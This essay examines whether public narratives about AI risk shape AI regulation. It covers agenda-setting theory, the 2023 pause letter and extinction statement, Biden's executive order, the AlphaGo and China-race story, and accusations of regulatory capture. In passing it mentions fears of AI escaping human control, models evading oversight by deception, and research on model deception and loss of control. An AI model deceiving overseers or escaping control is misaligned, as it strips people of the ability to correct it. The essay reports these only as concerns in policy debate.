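# Do Public Narratives About AI Risk Drive AI Regulation?

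## What it would mean for public talk to drive AI rules

AI regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and official standards that govern how companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and how people may use them. The European Commission proposed the European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, in 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024. Public debate about AI intensified greatly between those dates. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, signed by researchers and company heads, calling for a six-month pause in the development of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru replied that AI's concrete, present risks deserved the attention instead, as Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues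 (2024) recount in *Setting the AI Agenda*, a study of the Swedish debate.

Observers disagree about how public talk about AI risk is connected to AI laws. Some credit or blame public warnings for the laws. Others think AI companies steer both the warnings and the laws, and still others attribute the laws to accidents, elections and routine government work. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "drive" and "rules" can each mean several things.

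### Narratives, frames and agendas

A risk narrative is a public account of what harm AI may do, to whom, who is to blame and what should happen next. Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues, including Anita Gohdes, distinguished four narratives in "We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2024). According to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from the Hertie School, where Gohdes teaches, they found that news about AI surged in 2023 and that 46% of the articles on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, were negative.

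People who tell the existential risk narrative warn that future AI systems could escape human control and cause catastrophe or even human extinction. Effective accelerationists want rapid development because they expect AI to solve global problems and consider the risks minimal. People who tell the narrative of real, immediate societal risks prioritize deepfakes (fabricated but convincing images or recordings), environmental damage and unequal access to AI over speculative harms. Advocates of the balanced risks narrative want a single system of governance for both existential and immediate risks.

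The four narratives differ somewhat in kind. The balanced narrative is closer to a position on governance than to a story about harm, and the accelerationists mostly talk about benefits. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), an analysis of manifesto-style texts, has only three groups: existential risk proponents, accelerationists, and critical scholars who stress present harms rooted in inequality. Both works also claim that a dominant narrative can push other concerns or policies out of consideration, but neither settles whether this happens. Gilardi and his co-authors ask for independent research on the point, and manifestos can show how a group argues but not whether any official listened.

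An issue frame is a smaller unit than a narrative. It stresses some aspects of an issue and leaves others out, with or without a villain and a remedy. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) uses three frames prominent in American AI policy: innovation (growth and productivity), ethics (bias, rights, safety) and competition (the danger of losing a technological contest to China). Competition is not a separate narrative among Gilardi's four, although Schiff describes a remarkable consensus on it between the two American parties. Anyone who looks only for stories about AI's dangers may therefore miss one of the main ways politicians talk about AI.

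The political scientist John Kingdon, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, defines the agenda as the list of subjects or problems to which government officials are paying attention. Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues get onto that list and others do not. Schiff distinguishes this institutional agenda from the public agenda, which is whatever citizens are paying attention to. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which is different from their opinion on the issue. For example, a voter may think AI is dangerous but care more about rent.

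### Four outcomes

"Driving AI rules" can mean changing public attention, official attention, the content of rules, or their enforcement. Public attention appears in news coverage and in surveys of what people worry about. Official attention appears in hearings, speeches and bills. The content of rules is whom a law covers, what it requires of them, and what it exempts. Enforcement comes afterwards and involves whether a regulator, with the budget and staff it has, inspects anyone.

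Suppose a group of biologists warns that chatbots could help a terrorist make a virus. Newspapers cover the story for three weeks. The share of citizens who name AI among the country's main problems rises from 2% to 11%, parliament holds two hearings, and a minister promises action. The government then passes a bill that its justice ministry drafted two years earlier, which requires companies to label AI-generated images and contains nothing about biology. The new regulator has six employees and opens no cases in its first two years. The warning increased public and official attention and perhaps hastened the vote, but it didn't change the bill's wording or enforcement. A researcher would find a strong effect by counting hearings but none by comparing drafts of the bill.

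In the real Swedish case, there was a milder separation between the national debate and the institution that wrote the binding rules. Bruinsma and colleagues searched newspaper opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10; the other four came from authors with ties to both companies and universities. Opinion pages are an imperfect gauge of who is involved, since professors write for them readily and ministers have other ways to act. But the Swedish parliament stayed relatively quiet, and the binding law came from the European Union.

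In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, political scientist Landry Signé (2026) asks why some problems reach government agendas and, as a separate question, why governments never adopt some of the policies that get there.

### How issues reach governments

The classic evidence on news and public attention comes from the American presidential campaign of 1968. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news. The correlation between the prominence of issues in major news items and their importance to voters was 0.967,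 where 1 is a perfect match.

McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were just absorbing news about the candidate they favoured. Among the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons. They adopted the political scientist Bernard Cohen's formula that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". By this reasoning, heavy coverage of AI could make the issue seem more important to people without moving anyone towards a particular law.

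The study is weak evidence for a causal claim, as McCombs and Shaw said themselves. It covers one town over a few weeks, it compares voters as a group with the media as a group, and its tables name only five substantive issues. Editors may also have printed what they knew readers cared about. Bruinsma and colleagues cite later Swedish research that adds some support. It found that issues with more news coverage came to seem more important to the public over time, though the effect did not appear for issues low on the media agenda. The theory has also moved closer to framing. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how researchers who had studied the prominence of issues went on to study the prominence of an issue's attributes. For AI, that would mean studying which aspects of it the news emphasizes, as well as how much coverage it gets.

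News coverage also changes who takes part in a policy dispute. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that a third person who joins a quarrel between two others changes the balance of forces, whatever he does. The side that is winning in private therefore wants to keep the quarrel private, while the losing side appeals to public authority and tries to bring more people in. Schiff connects this to technology policy, arguing that complex issues with little public attention invite "board room politics", in which officials and firms decide among themselves and regulatory capture (regulation that serves the regulated firms' interests) becomes likely. A warning about AI could thus change a law, even if none of its wording appears in the law, by bringing parents, trade unions or churches into a negotiation that had involved one agency and four companies.

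Schattschneider also described two limits on the public's influence. A conflict loses public attention mainly to bigger conflicts, so an argument over AI may fade because of a war or a recession, without anyone having won it. Wide participation also does not give the participants control over the choices in front of them, and he thought the greatest power lay in "the definition of the alternatives". He offered all this as a way of looking at politics, not as something one could prove, and it is best used that way.

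In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" to describe how public interest in a problem rises and fades. At first the problem exists but few people notice it. The public then discovers it with alarm and becomes enthusiastic about solving it. Next, people realise what progress would cost, their interest gradually declines, and finally the issue lingers with little attention. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, gives the pessimistic reading that attention seldom lasts long enough to produce the pressure for effective change.

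Downs relied on his impression of environmental politics, without measurements. For *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) coded 2,071 events in which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and mid-1982. Activity came in waves, with two-thirds of the events in environmental policy falling after 1969. In five fields where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. The busiest periods for organisations coincided with the peak of public concern or came just after it. A short burst of alarm can therefore leave behind a permanent office whose staff have their own reasons to keep attention on the subject. Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether people discover the costs before or after the government acts. This matters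 for AI because if people discover the costs first, the alarm may fade with nothing enacted.

Kingdon's theory explains why people who raise an alarm may get a law that others designed. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, divides policymaking into three separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem; in the policy stream, specialists work on proposals; and the politics stream includes the national mood and the motives of those in office. A policy window is the short period in which the three meet and change becomes possible. Attention usually shifts faster than anyone can draft a bill, so the proposal has to exist beforehand, and most windows close with nothing adopted. Risk narratives chiefly affect what people see as a problem and the national mood. The text of the law comes from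 specialists in the policy stream, who may have written it with a different problem in mind, as the justice ministry did with its labels.

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones look at policy over decades and restate their theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which most policy hardly moves for years and then changes abruptly. During the quiet periods, a small community of agencies, experts and interest groups holds a policy monopoly. This monopoly rests on a favourable policy image (the accepted way of thinking about the subject) and a stable venue (the institution with the authority to decide). Pressure from one side meets counter-pressure from the other, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature.

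In abrupt change, by contrast, each step makes the next more likely. Politicians copy one another, and people who can attend to only a few aspects of an issue at a time suddenly attend to a new one. A change of venue may start the process. Baumgartner and Jones give the example of tobacco, where Mississippi's attorney general developed new legal theories, others copied them, and the industry ended up with a settlement costing it hundreds of billions of dollars.

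This theory makes the effect of warnings harder to measure. If policy responds in bursts, ten years of warnings without result do not prove that warnings are useless, because a large change may come in the eleventh year. A small, almost accidental event can also set off a large change, and people who were issuing warnings at the time will be tempted to take credit for it.

### Three rival explanations

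Three competing claims could explain the link between public talk about AI and AI rules. The first is that public warnings drive policy, because people who hear of a danger demand protection and officials respond. The second is that industry drives both talk and rules, because companies supply much of the public story about AI and much of the advice officials rely on. The third is that incidents and institutions drive both. A focusing event (a sudden, visible incident that draws public and official attention at once) starts the talk and the lawmaking together, and parties, courts and legislative procedure then determine the outcome.

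| If this claim is right | Timing | Wording | When public alarm and company preference conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings drive policy | Public concern rises before official activity, which slackens as concern fades | Laws address the harms, culprits and remedies named in prominent warnings, including some that no company proposed | Rules become stricter despite company opposition, at least while alarm is high |
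| Industry drives both | Company campaigns and lobbying come before both the coverage and the bill; some rules pass while the public is looking elsewhere | Laws follow company submissions and require what leading firms already do | Bills die, weaken or give way to voluntary promises |
| Incidents and institutions drive both | Talk and official activity rise together after an incident, then lawmaking keeps to its own calendar | Laws resemble earlier laws and the habits of the body that drafts them, and so differ between countries that heard the same warnings | The result depends on who holds the votes and vetoes, more than on the strength of either side's campaign |

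Of the three columns, timing is the least useful for telling the claims apart, for reasons given below. Wording is better because a phrase or numerical threshold can sometimes be traced to its source document. But wording doesn't help when campaigners and companies ask for the same thing, as they may when both favour safety tests that the largest firms already run. Conflict between alarm and company preference is the most useful because the first two claims then predict opposite results.

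A researcher also has to account for conflicts that never became visible. Schattschneider thought that the most effective way to control a dispute was to keep it out of the public domain. If companies often manage this, the visible disputes are a biased sample, because the public has already been drawn into them. Counting only those disputes would make public alarm look stronger than it is.

More than one claim may also be true, each for a different outcome. For example, warnings could put AI on the agenda while companies shape the exemptions, and neither might affect a regulator's budget.

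### Why order in time does not prove cause

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT and the open letter, so the debates of 2023 cannot have produced the proposal, though they may have altered the later text. Bruinsma and colleagues write that the Commission moved swiftly "in response to" the debates on AI risk, and debates before the proposal may have influenced it.

The more general difficulty is confounding, where a third factor causes both the talk and the rules, making it look as if the talk caused the rules. Here that factor is usually a new capability or an incident. When a company releases a much stronger system, or a system injures someone, journalists, campaigners and officials all react to the same event. A newspaper can respond in a day and a parliament needs months or years, so the talk will nearly always come first, even if it has no influence on legislators.

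The order of events can mislead in other ways. Campaigners often time their warnings for a vote they know is coming, so the expected vote causes the warning. Officials can also shape public opinion. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research on Sweden in the 1980s and 1990s in which voters took their views on computers and robotics from party representatives, not the reverse.

Statistical tests of timing can remove part of the problem by measuring whether earlier public attention helps to forecast official attention beyond what officials' own past behaviour predicts. They do not rule out a confounder that reaches the public first and officials a few weeks later. Schiff, who uses such tests, warns that they may "only be able to nod towards causation" and that a match between public and official attention may be no more than congruence. Stronger evidence has to come from other methods. Experiments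 can vary what people read while holding events constant, and successive drafts of a law can show when a clause entered and who had asked for it. Comparisons between countries also help, since a new chatbot reaches many of them at about the same time, but countries that differ in their public debate usually differ in their institutions too.

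## The view that public warnings set the agenda

In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), the legal scholar Claire Boine argues that stories about AI are "central drivers" of law and policy across borders. AI is new and changes quickly, and even experts understand it poorly, so officials who have to act anyway rely on stories they already know, such as Frankenstein or the Cold War. Those stories shape which policies seem reasonable to them. An official who sees a cold war with China, for example, will find export controls natural and joint work on AI safety naive or even dangerous.

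Boine adds that people who act on a story can make it come true. Governments that expect hostility, for example, adopt suspicious policies that provoke it. She also writes that most people who joined OpenAI early believed in the goal of artificial general intelligence (AI as competent as people at every task), and that this belief led them to achieve results others had thought impossible. She rejects the idea that the company talked about the goal merely to inflate its value.

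The claim is very broad, because Boine counts both public metaphors and experts' mental models as narratives. By that definition, almost every policy has a narrative behind it, since every official who acts believes something about how the world works. Public warnings are a much smaller category, and they could have no effect even if beliefs in general matter a great deal.

### From visions to budgets

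Scholars of science and technology use a more exact term, "sociotechnical imaginaries." *The Stories We Govern By* quotes Sheila Jasanoff's definition of these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about. A novelist's private vision or a popular film is not an imaginary until a ministry or company builds its plans around it. In earlier work with Sang-Hyun Kim, Jasanoff linked imaginaries to the use of state power, as when governments choose priorities and allocate money.

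*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) applies the idea to the AI strategies that China, the United States, France and Germany published between 2016 and 2020. The four governments hoped for very different societies but told nearly the same story: AI is coming whatever anyone does, the country needs it to compete and prosper, nobody knows how it will turn out, and so national leaders must step in. Once a government announces a future and spends money on it, institutions and investors come to depend on the promise, and it becomes an obligation. Bareis and Katzenbach call this a "performative lock-in".

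This explains how public warnings could set the agenda, but it also makes the direction of causation less certain. Bareis and Katzenbach treat governments as powerful sources of stories about AI as well as an audience for them. When a strategy paper and newspapers both describe an AI race, officials may have taken the idea from the newspapers, or the newspapers from officials. Under Jasanoff's definition, a vision counts as an imaginary only once institutions have stabilised it, so the finding that imaginaries shape institutions is partly true by definition.

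*The Stories We Govern By* deals more directly with risk. Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev read one text for each of their three groups, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" for the accelerationists, and point to similar assumptions in several governments' policies. They say they don't know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and they leave that question to future interviews. They don't measure any effect on policy, so the similarities are only a reason to look for influence.

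### From a board game to chip factories

In the first case study, Boine tries to supply the missing links. It begins in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, 4–1. More than 200 million people watched. Go comes from China, where scholars once had to master it as one of four arts, and many people had thought it took an intuition no machine possessed. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The Chinese authorities banned live coverage of the match. Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

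The story then spread to the United States. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment" in a 2018 book, after the Soviet satellite that had shocked Americans into the space race. In October 2018 the magazine *Wired* cited Lee in an article about an "AI cold war". Boine thinks the comparison led Americans to project their own memories of national mobilisation onto China.

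The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, issued its final report in March 2021. The commissioners wrote that the Go victory had "shocked other nations into action" but had not moved the United States in the same way. They also warned that the country depended on chips from Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China, and recommended large federal investment in domestic production. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included $52 billion in subsidies for chipmakers, and a separate defence law that authorised up to $2 billion a year to help arm Taiwan. On Boine's account, worry about AI competitiveness had led to measures to keep China from ever controlling the island.

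Some links in this chain have better evidence than others. The link between Go and the Chinese plan is supported by testimony from insiders. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who had advised on the plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. The label was circulating a year before Lee's book and came from people close to the drafting, though they too were speaking to an American newspaper. There is less evidence than the number of later retellings suggests. The news site Quartz and an article posted by the think tank CNAS (2017) both rely on the same *New York Times* interview with these two professors, whom the *Times* did not name. A later report from Harvard's Belfer Center draws on Lee's book.

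Ding offers some evidence, independent of the professors, that public and official attention rose quickly after the match with Lee Sedol. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, had their biggest jump of 2016 just after the match. In April 2016, thinkers from the Chinese military attended a workshop on what the match implied for command and decision-making.

But Chinese officials had started planning earlier. CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows that they wrote it in May 2016 to carry out a 2015 State Council policy. The Wilson Center (2017) notes that the government listed smart sensors and smart robots among its priority technologies in 2006. In February 2017, three months before Ke Jie's match, the government added a programme called "AI 2.0" to its science megaprojects, a list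 that brings substantial funding. Around the time of the match, the *Times* reported that Beijing was preparing a multibillion-dollar AI initiative, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*. In a book extract published by the Asia Society, Lee stresses that the 2017 plan appeared less than two months after Ke's last game. Ke's match came too late to have started the plan, but the first match could still have hastened it or made it more ambitious.

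In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, the computer scientist Yunhe Pan (2016) urged China to take up AI 2.0, an idea that the Chinese Academy of Engineering then proposed as a megaproject. He notes that AlphaGo's win shocked much of the media and drew new attention, but his main reasons are that sensors and smartphones are everywhere, data are piling up, and cities, hospitals and factories want better software. He also points out that DeepMind's software had improved the power efficiency of a Google data centre by 15%, while China's data centres were consuming as much power as the Three Gorges dam generates. His argument suggests that, in Kingdon's terms, specialists already had a proposal and AlphaGo helped to open a policy window for it.

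In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), the plan's translators, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, explain it without citing Go. They call it a legacy of central planning, in which leaders identify one fundamental problem, here the gap between the nation's needs and its productivity, and derive layers of smaller problems from it. They also think the Ministry of Science and Technology influenced the plan. The ministry was losing influence, and the plan linked AI to virtually all of its other major programmes and gave it the office in charge of implementation. They suspect some passages were included only to soothe rival agencies.

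Foreign governments' policies were another influence. The Obama administration issued three reports on AI starting in October 2016, and Canada published a national AI strategy in March 2017. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, Ding says that some Chinese policymakers took the American reports as a sign that the United States was much further ahead in its planning. Searches on Baidu jumped again. Copying a competitor's policy is different from responding to a public narrative, although a belief in a race would help explain why officials wanted to copy it.

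How Americans then read the Chinese plan matters more to Boine's thesis. She points out that the plan never mentioned the United States, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) confirms this. It doesn't mention AlphaGo either. But American readers had some basis in the text for seeing a rivalry, because the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and complained that the major developed countries were using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security.

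They may well have exaggerated it, and this is the strongest part of Boine's case. Ding's rough index of AI capability in 2018 gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already pulled ahead. A writer on a Council on Foreign Relations blog granted that China was still behind overall but called for a surge of attention and money on the scale of the space race. China's capabilities alone do not explain so much alarm, though a familiar story about a sleeping superpower might.

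The last link, from the commission to the chip subsidies, is the weakest. The subsidy bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 7178* (2020), dates from 11 June 2020. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reported that Congress put much of the bill into the annual defence act near the end of that year and overrode a presidential veto to pass it. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors, CHIPS for America, and Appropriations* also places the programme in that act. The programme was therefore already law and lacked only funding when the commission recommended chip subsidies in its final report. The commission, known as the NSCAI, may have had some earlier influence, since it had issued interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020. But members of Congress had reasons to act that did not depend on a story about Go. A chip shortage during the pandemic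 had stopped car factories, and the United States did depend on Taiwan for chips.

The American export controls of October 2022, which kept the most advanced AI chips from China, would suit Boine's argument better because they targeted AI itself. She says the Cold War story makes such controls feel necessary, but she doesn't trace how officials decided on them.

Even if every link held, the case would also be limited as evidence about regulation. People who told the AlphaGo story feared that someone else would build AI first, so they wanted their governments to promote the technology. The governments mostly responded with plans and subsidies. Boine's second case concerns the European Union's AI Act, whose drafting history needs separate treatment. The best-known test of warnings about AI's own dangers came in 2023.

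### The warnings of 2023

The pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. No government did so. A week later the British government published a white paper, clearly drafted before the letter came out, that proposed no new AI law for the time being and left the work to existing regulators.

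The British government's emphasis shifted towards existential risk in May. On the 24th the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. On the 30th the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said in a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of the same three companies. People have disputed the executives' motives ever since. Sunak said he wanted the public to be reassured that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

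The dates are weaker evidence for this view than they first appear. Sunak's office was using the language of existential risk six days before the one-sentence warning was published, so the warning cannot have introduced it. The language might have come from the pause letter, the press coverage that followed, or the three executives, who had delivered their message in person before making it public. Since some of the same people had private access and signed the public warning in the same week, the order of events alone cannot show which mattered.

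Sunak's own words are better evidence. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the extinction statement, attributed it to leading AI experts, and announced a new AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Heads of government seldom cite a specific public warning as a reason for their actions. By his account, the warning had reached the top of his agenda but had not persuaded him to make a rule. In the same speech he told people not to lose sleep over this risk and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

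The summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but the declaration did not commit them to any specific action.

President Joe Biden signed executive order 14110 two days before the summit opened. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had been impressed by fake images of himself and his dog, and by cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it had given him plenty more to worry about. White House staff tell such anecdotes for effect, and this one is weak evidence. Still, the film fits Boine's argument, and Reed's list does not include the extinction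 statement.

The text of the order supports the same conclusion. In its opening section, Biden named fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers and threats to national security. The word "extinction" does not appear, but the fear of losing control does appear in a definition, which covers models that could evade human oversight by deception. The order's best-known provision required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share their safety test results. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, read that threshold as a sign that officials equated computing power with danger, an assumption common among people who worry about catastrophic AI.

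Biden's order partly matches the pause letter. The signatories had asked governments to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power, and to develop watermarks for AI-generated content. The order dealt with all three but did not include a pause, the demand that gave the letter its title. But specialists had been proposing the three measures before the letter. The White House had also published a non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022 and obtained voluntary promises from leading companies in July 2023, so part of the order continued work already under way.

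### Whether a short-lived effect counts

The order lasted less than fifteen months. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed his own order, declaring that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI.

The summits also moved away from their focus on safety. In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety, although sixteen companies also promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Within days, the British government renamed its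 AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India hosted an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

The warnings of 2023 probably helped drive policy in the sense of getting AI risk onto the agenda. The later decline in attention, which fits Downs's expectation that attention fades, doesn't cancel that effect. The evidence that the warnings decided the rules is weaker, but the short life of the American executive order is a misleading measure of how weak. A president can undo a predecessor's order with a signature, whereas repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress. The warnings prompted action from the executive branch, which could act within months but whose actions are also the easiest to reverse. If Congress had enacted the order's reporting duty in 2023, the same warnings would now seem much more powerful.

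Parts of the 2023 response also remained after the mood that produced them had passed. The British institute survived a change of government in July 2024 as well as its change of name. According to *The Stories We Govern By*, it studies deception by models and loss of control along with misuse and bias. If so, it is the kind of lasting office that Peters and Hogwood found after earlier bursts of concern in Washington. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations outlasted the order that made it prominent and reappeared in California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Few of the people who signed a letter about extinction probably had that number in mind.

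The 2025 reversal poses a different problem for Boine's broader thesis. Trump's order also had a narrative behind it, the one from her AlphaGo case about a race that America must not lose. She could cite both the Biden order and its revocation as proof that narratives drive policy, but a claim that fits both events equally well cannot explain why one gave way to the other. Americans had been hearing about the race since 2017, and they were still hearing about extinction after January 2025. The obvious change was the new president, who was still in office when the next great wave of warnings came in September 2026.

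## The view that industry shapes the story and the rules

Some people think industry drives both the public narrative about AI risk and the regulation. In May 2023, the heads of three AI companies met the British prime minister and then signed the public statement on extinction, and people who hold this view see the two events as parts of a single campaign. Critics usually call the result regulatory capture, a term that has a longer history and a stricter meaning than the way it is used in most arguments about AI would suggest.

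### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and uses it for its own benefit. A licensing rule that keeps out newcomers may be worth millions to each established firm but cost each customer only a few cents, so the firms lobby for it and the customers don't notice. This classic form of regulatory capture produces too much regulation, aimed at competitors.

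Later scholars also count weak regulation as capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as an industry repeatedly turning regulation, as written or as applied, away from the public interest and towards its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* considers this definition more precise than the usual claims. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show that the public lost, that the industry gained, and that the industry's own conduct caused this. In ProMarket, Carpenter admits that the public interest is hard to define and suggests looking for it in statutes that have survived challenge in court. That is little help with AI in the United States, where Congress has passed no general AI law.

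Information capture is a narrower idea. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how American regulators are overwhelmed with material because neither Congress nor the courts make anyone filter it. Participants have good reason to submit too much, and those with the most engineers and lawyers gain an advantage. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any way companies shape what policymakers know, including by withholding information.

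Carpenter and Moss think observers diagnose capture far too readily. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars and politicians have since quoted the letter as proof of capture, though it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected. In a later case, large textile firms that had complied with a rule on cotton dust stopped asking the government to change it, and an economist inferred that they valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss point out that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support would explain equally well why the firms stopped asking.

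The same caution applies to AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Carpenter's position that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. A company may like a rule because it is sensible. Officials can also write bad rules without industry influence, and *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, offers laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence as other explanations.

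### Three different accusations

Critics of AI companies run together at least three accusations, and evidence for one can count against another.

Some say that companies promote talk of catastrophe, either for prestige or to obtain rules that burden their rivals. Critical scholars made the prestige argument early, saying that warnings of catastrophe make a company's product seem powerful. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on a well-known paper about language models complained that the pause letter spread "fearmongering and AI hype", and that such language exaggerates what the systems can do.

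Investors and rival technologists preferred the argument about competitors. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, borrowed an economist's story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers wanted the ban because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen cast people who sincerely warned of AI doom as the Baptists, and company heads who wanted a government-approved cartel as the bootleggers. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of attempting regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation.

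The bootlegger story has the merit of not requiring anyone to be lying about the danger. Dickinson's account in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) doesn't even require companies to spread the fear. He argues that new technologies have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that large firms shape the legislation once it is on the way because they are the best organised group involved.

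A second accusation, almost the reverse of the first, is that companies talk about innovation and a race with China to keep governments from making rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) writes that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI, a bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) attributes the companies' "narrative power", their ability to make a chosen way of talking about AI seem natural, to their hold on computing infrastructure and to governments' loss of technical staff over decades. However, companies did not have to invent the race, because officials in Washington and Beijing believed in it by 2018, although a former head of Google led the American commission that promoted the idea.

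The last accusation has little to do with public stories. Companies may leave press coverage alone, and even publicly support regulation, while their lobbyists change definitions and exemptions in private. Congressional staff and policy researchers are the most likely to make this accusation because they see the drafts.

Together, the three accusations can explain any outcome. A strict law can be blamed on companies that want a barrier against rivals, a weak law on lobbyists, and the absence of a law on the talk of innovation. No outcome could contradict all three combined, so they are only worth testing separately. If companies stoke fear to get strict rules, they should support strict bills. If they talk up the race to avoid rules, they should oppose those bills. If they prefer to influence the wording of bills, their public and private positions should differ.

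Some accusers blame interests other than the AI industry. *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* (The National Interest, 2024) attributes new rules to a well-financed "AI Safety" lobby driven by fear. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, whose incomes AI may threaten, could capture an AI regulator as easily as AI companies could. Neither case would count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which covers only the regulated industry, but Chalkidis and Søgaard's *Brainrot* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes other special interests. The difference matters because a law that protects doctors from AI may be as bad for patients as one that protects OpenAI from competitors.

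### Which stories companies tell

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "playing victim", and for narratives that people used to justify them. Two researchers independently read each article. They agreed on 249 instances of the mechanisms and found justifying narratives in 49 articles. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of all 100 articles. Next were complaints about red tape (15%), appeals to the national interest, including the race against foreign powers, and appeals to competitiveness (12%).

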